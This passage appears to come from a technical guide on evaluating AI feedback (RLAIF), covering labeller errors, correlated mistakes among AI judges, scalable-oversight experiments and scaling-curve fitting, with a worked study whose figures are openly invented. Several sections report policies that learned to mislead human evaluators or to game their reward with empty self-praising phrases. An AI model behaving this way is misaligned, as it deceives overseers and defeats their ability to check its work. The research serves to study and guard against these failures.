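The experiment was deliberately severe, because Zhou kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning before it answered. If $a$ is the share of answers that are correct, $f$ the share of wrong answers the labeller accepts and $m$ the share of right answers it rejects, the gap between acceptance and accuracy is

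$$(1-a)f-am\;\le\;1-a.$$

At 20% accuracy, the gap can reach 80 points, and Zhou measured 74. When the model could reason and started at 84% accuracy, the gap was nine points. A team that tests self-labelling only on questions the policy usually gets right will therefore see little drift, even if the labeller accepts most wrong answers.

Making the labeller write its own answer before judging reduced its acceptance of wrong answers to about 1%. This works when the labeller can solve the problem and the problem has a single answer to match, which summaries and advice rarely have. For a policy meant to give advice, a team can still include some questions with known answers in every round, without using those answers in training.

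A policy's measured improvement in accuracy can depend on how it chooses its answers. After 50 updates with a 3B judge, Wang's larger policy was 23 points more accurate when it sampled answers at random. But when it always chose the most likely next token, its accuracy changed by only 3.5 points, which may be noise. Training had mostly made it give its usual answer more often. Measuring accuracy both ways after each round shows whether the policy has learned to solve new problems or has only become more consistent.

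## Testing where people cannot judge reliably

Developers most want AI feedback for work that people struggle to judge, such as long legal arguments or large programs. On such work, a labeller that is better than people will often disagree with them. Human mistakes cap the agreement rate and shrink the measured difference between a good labeller and a better one.

Suppose people pick the better of two answers on 70% of pairs, an old AI labeller does so on 85%, and a new one on 95%. The new labeller makes two thirds fewer errors than the old one. But if both labellers' mistakes are independent of people's, agreement with people rises only from 64% (0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.15) to 68%. With a separate random sample for each labeller, a team would need about 2,200 human-labelled pairs per labeller for an 80% chance of detecting that rise. If the better answer in each pair were already known, the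 team would need only about 140 pairs per labeller to detect the improvement in accuracy.

Agreement with people can even fall when the labeller improves. Suppose people are wrong on 30% of pairs, and the old labeller was wrong on half of those and right on all other pairs. It disagreed with people only on the 15% of pairs where it was right and they were wrong, so agreement was 85%. The new labeller shares people's mistakes on 5% of pairs and is right where they are wrong on 25%, so agreement drops to 75%. A team that chose by agreement would keep the worse labeller.

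Evaluators have four main substitutes for ordinary human labels.

### Tasks with hidden answers

The easiest test to run uses questions whose answers the team knows and the labeller doesn't see. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine AI judges marked free-form answers to difficult exam questions as right or wrong without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its own family, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 51%. The judge accepted too many answers from both models and ranked the weaker one higher.

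Such results may not carry over to tasks without an answer key. Questions with a key tend to have short, definite answers, and a labeller that marks them well may still judge a research plan poorly. The labeller may also have seen the answers in training, so new questions are safer than a well-known benchmark.

### Experts with more time

A panel of careful experts can label examples from the real task. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used labels from high-quality raters as the truth for 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Crowd workers checking the same sentences for accuracy were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for an AI rater that searched the web.

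Adding more ordinary raters didn't close the gap. The majority vote of crowd workers, with an average of 5.5 per sentence, was right on 80.6% of sentences. Five workers with independent errors would have reached about 90%, so the workers evidently made many of the same mistakes.

Experts are expensive and disagree with each other, as the researchers who rated proposals for TASTE did. Their labels stop being a useful standard once the AI labeller judges better than they do.

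### Non-experts with AI help

Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, tests whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. Researchers choose a task on which the model is better than non-experts but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts judge the result only at the end.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants could chat with a 52-billion-parameter assistant but not retrain it, and the researchers used existing answer keys instead of experts. Participants answered exam questions from MMLU in one task and questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words in the other, where they had only five minutes per question.

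| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, from earlier estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model beat both people alone and the model alone, but the experiment was small and its conditions favoured the participants. Each task had 100 questions per condition and four participants, after the researchers excluded one person from each group who had done better unaided than the model. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which would be impossible on a task that people can't judge. Even so, only 81% of their pooled answers to the exam questions were right when those answers had the highest possible confidence.

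In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that people did worse on exam questions when they talked to the model for more than one turn. Some of the gain may therefore have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't.

In one experiment, 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, which most of them knew little about. They answered 55% of the questions correctly on their own and 71% after talking to a GPT-3.5 model. The model alone answered 75% correctly, so people would have done better by always accepting its answer. Reading the model's arguments for both options helped when its own answer was wrong but didn't significantly improve accuracy overall.

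Jain and colleagues got better results by dividing the work between an AI rater and a crowd of people. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the crowd's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the crowd's verdicts for those sentences raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. Giving the crowd the AI's search results and evidence, but not its verdict, raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. People who also saw the AI's verdict and confidence relied on the verdict too much. The benefit of the evidence disappeared as raters gained practice, so a team would have to repeat the test over time.

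Researchers still use the design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people who want software but can't fully specify or check it. For RLAIF, a team could train one policy on AI labels and another on labels from assisted non-experts, then have experts compare the two policies. The model that assists the non-experts should not be the one that produces the AI labels, because people may pass on its mistakes.

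### Outcomes that become known later

Some judgements can be checked against later events. For example, a labeller can compare two forecasts today, and the team can check the labeller's choice when the result is known. But outcomes take time and depend partly on luck, and many kinds of advice never lead to a clear outcome.

Testing on past events avoids the wait for outcomes but risks leakage, because the model may have read about the outcome in training. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested three models on 568 forecasting questions, of which 414 remained after a check for leaked answers. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77 on the full set and 0.78 on the smaller one. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, but the study cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

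### When people approve of more wrong answers

Training can also make people's judgements less reliable. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared answers from before and after PPO training on whether they were correct, whether people thought they were correct, and how they scored on the reward used in training.

One policy, based on Llama 2 7B, chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Another, based on DeepSeek-Coder 7B, wrote programs. Readers with no time limit labelled the story answers, and a full set of tests checked the programs. The human evaluators had three minutes for a story question and ten for a program, and earned more for correct judgements. They judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether the policy had produced an answer before or after training.

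| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the answers became more convincing but were still wrong. The trained story policy invented more believable evidence, and the trained programming policy wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests evaluators tried. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward instead, correctness improved and people were fooled far less often.

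In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the training code. The code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question and the argument but none of the story. Without the missing text, the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly and the reward models couldn't favour correct answers.

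Chandna and colleagues then repeated the story task with the chat-preference reward. They gave both models the full text, switched to Llama 3.1 and made the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the policy learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study.

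The original human results still show that people accepted more wrong answers after training. But they are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF does this, since a developer would normally give the models the text they need. They show what can happen when the reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which could also occur when a labeller judges answers beyond its own ability.

A labeller that catches planted errors may still miss the errors that training produces. In Wen and colleagues' last experiment, a detector was nearly perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on wrong programs from their own policy.

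### How alike are models' mistakes?

If people can't judge the finished policy, another AI model will probably have to, and its verdict is informative only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the labeller. Goel and colleagues measure this with chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). For multiple-choice questions with $k$ options each, it is

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+\frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{k-1}.$$

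Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models give the same answer when each samples an option from its own probabilities, averaged over the questions. The terms $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that models 1 and 2 put on the correct option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two unrelated models with those averages would agree. A score of 0 means the models agree no more often than unrelated models would, and 1 means complete agreement.

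Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, so that $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.653:

| Pattern of mistakes | CAPA |
|---|---|
| Same questions, same wrong options | 1.00 |
| Same questions, wrong options chosen at random | 0.62 |
| Independent | 0 |
| Never wrong on the same question | −0.15 |

An older measure, error consistency, gives the top two rows the same score because it records only whether each model was right.

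Goel and colleagues compared their nine judges with 39 other models. The more similar a model's mistakes were to the judge's, the more of its answers the judge accepted, with an average correlation of 0.84. More accurate models also tend to be more similar to a good judge, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. Self-preference, a judge's bias toward its own answers, therefore extends to other models that make similar mistakes.

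Similarity between models also affects training. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on weaker models' labels, the stronger models improved more on tasks where the two had made less similar mistakes. A policy may therefore improve less when its labeller shares its mistakes.

To test whether mistakes become more alike as models improve, the study divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, and harder questions explained little of the rise. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of it, because two capable models that both gave the correct answer where the key was wrong would count as sharing an error. The study covers only multiple-choice questions and models released by early 2025.

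### Replies from 2026

Later studies confirm that models share errors but don't establish that those errors keep growing more alike. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of ordinary language models and specialised judging models were correlated, even when the researchers switched to each vendor's higher tier. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

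The estimate that nine leading judges are worth only about two independent ones comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who calculates a panel's effective number of votes as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. When nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives 2.2 effective votes. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would give only 2.6 effective votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with over 99.9% if their errors had been independent.

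Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, so the models may have been right in some of the cases counted as shared errors. The same problem makes agreement rates misleading.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the judges' accuracy from the overlap in their mistakes. If two judges accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and these errors have a correlation of $\rho$, both accept a false claim at the rate

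$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

In a test of 15 open models, a simple classifier read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairs from the same family had an error correlation of 0.36, and both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims. For pairs from different families, the correlation fell to 0.26, but both models still accepted 8.9%. With another type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. Using an evaluator from an unrelated family is still a sensible precaution against favouritism, but using an accurate one may do more to catch mistakes that the labeller missed.

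Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that needs no answer key. For example, a team asks two judges separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. If both judges accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses judges that consistently choose the wrong claim. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models in a pair accepted were false, but the check could prove only 2% to 11% false. Failing the check therefore shows that a pair of judges is unreliable, but passing it is only weak evidence that the pair is reliable.

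### How shared errors raise every score

Shared errors matter more after training, because the policy learns to produce the mistakes that the labeller accepts. Suppose a policy answers 60% of questions correctly, and the labeller and the evaluator each accept every right answer and 20% of wrong ones. Both approve 68% of its answers. Training then leaves accuracy at 60% but replaces every wrong answer with one the labeller accepts. The labeller now approves 100%. Gorbett and colleagues' formula gives the evaluator's approval, if the evaluator treats these answers like any others the labeller wrongly accepts:

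| Correlation between the judges' errors | Evaluator's approval before | Evaluator's approval after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 68% |
| 0.25 | 68% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 84% |
| 1 | 68% | 100% |

The evaluator's scores seem to show that the policy has improved and that the labeller's feedback trained it well. A correlation of 0.25 is realistic, since Gorbett and colleagues found an average of about that for models' written verdicts.

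A team that picks the labeller whose policy scores best with the evaluator may therefore pick the one that shares the most mistakes with the evaluator. Comparing weak and strong labellers carries the same risk. If stronger models' mistakes are more alike, the evaluator's scores could rise with labeller strength even when the policies are no better.

Testing each judge separately can't reveal this, because every row of the table starts at 68%. On questions with hidden answers, the team should collect the wrong answers that the labeller accepts and count how many the evaluator also accepts. In the example, the evaluator would accept 20% of them if the judges were independent, and 60% if their correlation were 0.5.

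### Training on a model's verdicts without an answer key

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a model on AI verdicts alone and used correct answers withheld from training to see when this stopped working. The model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, solved grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K and then judged its own solutions. Its reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked "Is the answer correct?"

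Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a run rewarded for answers that were actually correct. Because training started from a pretrained model, some of the gain may have come from learning the required answer format, and a run with random rewards would show how much. When training continued, accuracy collapsed even though the reward kept rising. The model had learned to use empty phrases that made it rate its own answers highly, such as claiming that its answer was "the only logical conclusion".

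Adding three evaluators from other model families made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse. The policy found wrong solutions that most of the evaluators accepted, as the shared-error calculation would predict.

Showing the evaluator a few correct answers worked much better. Accuracy stayed stable when Rentschler and Roberts did this for 10% of training questions, and it declined only slightly at 1%. This may have worked with so few answers partly because the reward is the logarithm of the probability of "Yes". Raising that probability from 0.90 to 0.99 adds only 0.10 to the reward, while rejecting an answer with a probability of 0.001 gives a reward of −6.9. They didn't test this explanation, and known answers to arithmetic problems may not keep a labeller's judgments of essays reliable.

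They also tested whether an answer relies on the supplied text even when the text contradicts common knowledge, which is harder to label. Adding this question to a reward for correct answers raised accuracy on a separate 300-question test of that quality from 61.8% to 70.4%. However, average accuracy on held-out questions from the training datasets fell from 62.1% to 57.0%, and accuracy on DROP, one of the eight datasets, halved. A team that anchors training with known answers should therefore keep another set of them out of training, and that set should also test skills that the AI verdicts aren't meant to change.

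## Fitting the curve and reaching a verdict: a worked study

A scaling study produces a short table of scores. Before drawing a conclusion from it, the team needs a scale on which equal improvements look equal, an estimate of how much the scores vary by chance, and a curve that can forecast the score of a run nobody has done yet.

### From win rates to Elo

Win rates make a poor vertical axis because they flatten as they approach 100%. Elo ratings, which come from chess, don't. If policy A beats policy B on a share $p$ of prompts, counting ties as half, the gap between their ratings is

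$$R_A-R_B=400\,\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}.$$

Elo is the Bradley-Terry model in different units, with one unit of Bradley-Terry score equal to about 174 Elo points. A win rate of 60% corresponds to a lead of 70 points, and 71% to a lead of 156.

Large leads are harder to measure than small ones. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of the Elo difference is about 11 points near a 60% win rate and 25 near 95%. Converting win rates to Elo straightens the curve but doesn't restore the precision lost by choosing a weak opponent.

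Ratings from different evaluators also have different scales, so we can compare whether they rise or fall, but not their values. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies with small AI judges that had learned from a larger gold judge's labels. Over 140 updates, one small judge's rating of its policy rose from 1808 to 1971, while the gold judge's rating fell from 803 to 501.

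An Elo lead can also shrink with a different judge. Under the gold judge, policies trained by judges that answered directly led those trained by reasoning judges by 135 points with 4-billion-parameter judges and 269 with 14-billion-parameter ones. Those leads imply win rates of 69% and 82%. When Raychev and colleagues used a different judge, the policies trained by direct-answer judges won only 17 of 40 comparisons at the smaller size and 25 of 40 at the larger. Both shortfalls are too large for chance alone to explain.

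### Two games where Elo extrapolated

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) is the clearest recent test of forecasting in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained agents from scratch on two computer games, Starpilot and Craftax, and did not study language models. The games supply the true score, so there is no labeller to mislead and no proxy reward to exploit.

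At each compute budget, the researchers trained several model sizes with ten seeds each and estimated the best achievable result. To get Elo ratings for a single-player game, they had every agent play the same 1,024 reserved game instances. On each instance, the higher-scoring agent in each pair won. They set the rating of an agent that acts at random to zero.

They fitted a straight line to Elo against the logarithm of compute, using budgets from $10^{15}$ to $10^{17}$ floating-point operations. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. They tested the line at 10 times the largest fitted budget, then compared its forecast with the result of a run at 100 times that budget. They had used separate fits to set that run's model size and training settings.

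| Game and budget | Forecast Elo | Actual Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Starpilot, 10 times | 1152 | 1111 |
| Craftax, 10 times | 2043 | 2088 |
| Starpilot, 100 times | 1393 | 1312 |
| Craftax, 100 times | 2267 | 2186 |

Both forecasts at 100 times were about 80 points too high. An agent with the forecast rating would have beaten the real one 61% of the time, so the errors are modest. But in Craftax, the last tenfold increase added only about 100 points, less than half of what the line predicted, so the curve there may be starting to level off.

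Mean return, the average score per game, did much worse. In Starpilot, a line through it fitted the smaller budgets well but predicted the larger ones poorly. In Craftax, the line didn't fit even the smaller budgets. Zheng and colleagues explain that the size of a game's rewards doesn't track learning smoothly, whereas Elo depends only on which agent did better.

The overall trend in Craftax also hid a reversal. A larger model beat a smaller one at $10^{14}$ operations, lost to it at $3\times10^{14}$ and won again at $10^{15}$. The researchers suspect that agents first learned to fight enemies, then mostly stopped once they learned to enter a dungeon for bigger rewards. Swapping one skill for another doesn't need a larger model, and the smaller model could play more for the same compute, which would explain its temporary lead. Anyone who tested only the first two budgets would have concluded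 that larger models lose their advantage as compute grows.

### Why three points can't choose a curve

Two common candidates for a scaling curve are a logarithm, which keeps rising, and a power law that levels off:

$$R(M)=a+b\log_{10}M\qquad\text{or}\qquad R(M)=E-A\,M^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of labels and $E$ the ceiling. Suppose a team measures three label counts, each with a standard error of six Elo points. With these invented measurements, the best fits are:

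| Labels | Measured Elo | Logarithm | Levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 40 | 42 | 40 |
| 20,000 | 64 | 61 | 64 |
| 80,000 | 78 | 80 | 78 |
| 320,000 | | 99 | 86 |
| 5,120,000 | | 137 | 94 |

The levelling-off curve's perfect fit isn't evidence for it, because the curve has three adjustable parameters and can pass exactly through any three data points that rise by shrinking steps. The logarithm misses by at most three points, well within the error, so the data are consistent with both a ceiling of 98 and no ceiling at all.

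More points help less than one might expect. Even with ten points, Aouad and colleagues could barely distinguish a logarithm from the square root of a logarithm. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for curves that fitted four published sets of pretraining runs at least as well as the standard procedure's curve. At 300 times the largest run's compute, those curves gave estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss that differed by a factor of between 14 and 146.

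The standard procedure doesn't always find the best fit, and even curves whose fitting error is within 1% of the minimum can diverge widely. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore search the whole range of parameter values, discard regions where no curve could fit well, and report the highest and lowest forecasts from the rest. For a curve with one free exponent, a team can do something similar by trying many exponents and keeping all those that fit within the noise.

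The results may not follow a smooth curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On one of the 46, a trend visible in one set of models disappeared in another because those models covered too narrow a range. Both findings concern pretraining, but a study that varies the label count only from 50,000 to 100,000 could miss a trend for the same reason.

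### Forecasts and intervals

The best protection against choosing a curve to suit the data is to forecast the result of a larger run before starting it. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that most didn't validate their scaling laws in any meaningful way. They also found no consensus on how far a law can extrapolate.

Forecasting can work well where the measurements are precise. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a preregistered forecast that came within 0.2% of the final loss of a pretraining run 300 times larger than the runs used to make it. But the fitting method still mattered. *Meta Models* (2026) reports that, on seven large Delphi runs, Marin's forecast had an average error of 0.018, compared with 0.149 for a standard formula fitted to 81 smaller runs.

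Preference studies rarely fit a curve. Raychev and colleagues fitted Elo as a function of the logarithms of policy and judge size, and the fit explained 95% of the variation. But it used six coefficients for 16 configurations and held none out, so they rightly call it descriptive. Their intervals come from resampling stored comparisons between the same trained policies, so they don't include variation between training runs.

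Repeating whole runs gives a better interval. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) describes refitting the curve to 1,500 random samples of the runs, each drawn with replacement. With only three runs per setting, resampling within each setting makes the intervals about 18% too narrow, so a formula based on the spread pooled across settings is safer. Repeats also take the least compute at small scale. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) cites evidence that several small models can sometimes improve a fit more than one large one.

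These intervals don't account for the risk of choosing the wrong curve. *Conformalized Scaling Laws* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) shows in simulations that standard least-squares intervals are too narrow beyond the fitted range. A team should give a separate forecast and interval for each plausible curve.

### A study with 45 runs

A team wants to know whether more AI labels, or a larger labeller, would improve its summariser. Every figure in this example is invented. The team tests five label counts (3,000, 10,000, 30,000, 100,000 and 300,000) with small, medium and large labellers from one family. It runs each combination with three seeds, for a total of 45 runs.

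All the labellers judge the same pairs with the same prompt. The reward model's size, the policy and the number of updates stay fixed. Each seed changes the reward model's starting weights and the random sampling during training. Below 300,000 labels, the seed also changes which labels the run uses, because the random choice of 3,000 labels is part of the uncertainty.

Each policy's outputs are compared with those of the fine-tuned model it started from, which has a rating of zero. People judge 750 comparisons per policy, and an unrelated AI evaluator judges thousands more. Once the evaluator's bias is corrected, the combined result is about as precise as 1,000 human comparisons would give. At 67 cents each, the human judgements cost about $22,600, which is more than the $18,000 cost of 300,000 AI labels at 6 cents each.

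Before training, the team writes down which checkpoint will count and which curves it will fit. It also decides that an advantage over imitation must be at least 20 Elo points to matter.

These are the results for the four smaller counts. Each labeller's figure is the mean of three runs:

| Labels | Small | Medium | Large | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 31 | 52 | 58 | 47 |
| 10,000 | 57 | 67 | 92 | 72 |
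| 30,000 | 66 | 95 | 112 | 91 |
| 100,000 | 91 | 108 | 131 | 110 |

Runs with identical settings have a standard deviation of 14.5 points. Evaluation error alone has a standard deviation of about 11 points. Because variances add, the remaining variation between runs has a standard deviation of about 9 points. Each labeller's figure has a standard error of 8.4 points, and each nine-run average has a standard error of 4.8.

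Going from the small labeller to the large one adds 37 points on average (95% interval 25 to 49), about as much as using eight times as many labels. If the large labeller costs three times as much per label, it is the better purchase. But its curve isn't clearly steeper. Each tenfold increase in labels adds 47 points with the large labeller and 38 with the small one, and the interval for the difference runs from −12 to 32.

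### Forecasting the fifth count

The team fits the averages, which are more precise than any one labeller's results. The best logarithm is

$$R(M)=-94.8+41.2\log_{10}M,$$

so ten times as many labels adds 41 points, with an interval from 32 to 50. For the average of nine new runs at 300,000 labels, the 95% interval is

$$131\pm t\,s\sqrt{\frac{1}{9}\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{(x^*-\bar x)^2}{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2}\right)}=131\pm16.$$

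Here $s$ is 14.5, and $t$ is 2.06, the usual multiplier for a spread estimated from 36 runs in 12 groups. The $x_i$ are the base-10 logarithms of the four fitted counts, $\bar x$ is their mean, and $x^*$ is the logarithm of 300,000. The last term grows as the forecast moves away from the fitted counts.

The team records two other forecasts as well:

| Curve | Forecast at 300,000 | 95% interval | Forecast at 3 million |
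|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 131 | 115 to 147 | 172 |
| Square root of the logarithm | 128 | 113 to 144 | 163 |
| Levelling off, $117-4006/\sqrt{M}$ | 110 | 97 to 123 | 115 |

The levelling-off curve fits worst, but chance could explain its misses. Its fit also depends on the chosen exponent. Changing the exponent from 0.5 to 0.125 improves the fit and raises the best ceiling from 117 to 224. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a mistake in the limit a curve approaches distorts the estimated exponent.

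The nine largest runs can therefore show whether the gains continue or nearly stop, but they can't distinguish the logarithm from its square root. An average between 115 and 123 wouldn't rule out any of the three curves.

### Three possible outcomes

Nine comparison runs complete the study. Six imitate responses written by the large labeller, with three seeds each at the cost of 3,000 and 300,000 labels. Three use 300,000 coin-flip labels. The table gives three ways the results might turn out, in Elo points above the starting model:

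| Measurement | True gain | Gain only in proxy reward | Gain that imitation explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average at 300,000 labels | 133 | 108 | 133 |
| Change since 100,000 labels | +23 | −2 | +23 |
| Same change, judged by the labellers | +44 | +46 | +43 |
| Large labeller at 300,000 labels | 156 | 124 | 156 |
| Imitation at the same cost | 95 | 95 | 163 |
| Coin-flip labels | 5 | 5 | 5 |

**A true gain.** The average of 133 is close to the logarithmic curve's forecast and outside the levelling-off curve's interval. The gain since 100,000 labels is 23 points, give or take 14. With the large labeller, feedback beats imitation by 61 points, give or take 24, which exceeds the 20-point margin. Training on coin-flip labels produces almost no improvement, so the real labels caused the gain.

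This policy improved as the number of AI labels rose from 3,000 to 300,000, and feedback worked better than imitation at the top of that range. The forecast stayed accurate over a threefold increase in labels. That is a much easier test than the tenfold increase in the game study, so a forecast for 3 million labels would still be speculative.

The proxy reward (the labellers' ratings) keeps rising, but the independent rating has stopped rising. Its average of 108 falls outside the logarithmic curve's interval and fits the curve that levels off. Its change since 100,000 labels is between −16 and 12 points, while the logarithmic curve predicted a rise of about 20.

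The claim that more labels help holds up to 100,000 labels and fails beyond that. The labellers' ratings alone would have suggested steady scaling. Before giving up on more labels, the team should evaluate earlier checkpoints from the largest runs. If these score well above 108, training went past its peak, and stopping sooner may recover the gain. If they don't, the labellers' consistent errors are a more likely cause, and improving the labels is more worthwhile than collecting more.

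**Imitation explains the gain.** The scaling curve is identical to the one for a true gain, and the forecast succeeds just as well. But imitating the large labeller's responses gives 163 points for the same money, compared with 156 for feedback. Feedback's advantage is therefore −7 ± 24 points, or at most 17, which is below the margin the team set.

The policy improves with more AI labels, but feedback has no worthwhile advantage over imitation. Training on the stronger model's answers could have improved the policy as much. Fitting curves to the original 45 runs could not have shown this. The team should use imitation, which is simpler, and then test whether feedback adds anything on top of it.

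### A checklist for someone else's claim

| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Does the evidence match the claim: parity, improvement, predictability or advantage? | A tie with human labels at one size, presented as scaling |
| Did only one quantity change? | The stronger labeller also wrote the responses |
| How many settings are there, and how wide is the range? | Two settings, or a range of less than tenfold |
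| How many times did the researchers repeat each run? | One seed, with intervals that reflect only the test prompts |
| Who judged the finished policies? | The labeller, its close relative or the model that wrote the training responses |
| Did people judge a sample at every setting? | Human ratings only for the best model |
| Can the metric still rise? | Win rates above 90% against a weak opponent |
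| How did the researchers choose the checkpoint? | They took the best score from the same evaluator that reports the result |
| Which curves did they compare? | One curve, with a high $R^2$ as the only support |
| Did they forecast a larger run before training it? | Every point went into the fit |
| Do the proxy reward and an independent score appear together? | A plot of training reward alone |
| What did imitation achieve at the same cost? | No comparison, or imitation of a weaker model |
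| Did random labels fail to help? | No control, on a model known to improve under random rewards |
| Did length, accuracy or variety change? | Responses grow longer along with the score |
| How far beyond the largest run does the conclusion reach? | A forecast for 100 times the data, tested at three times |
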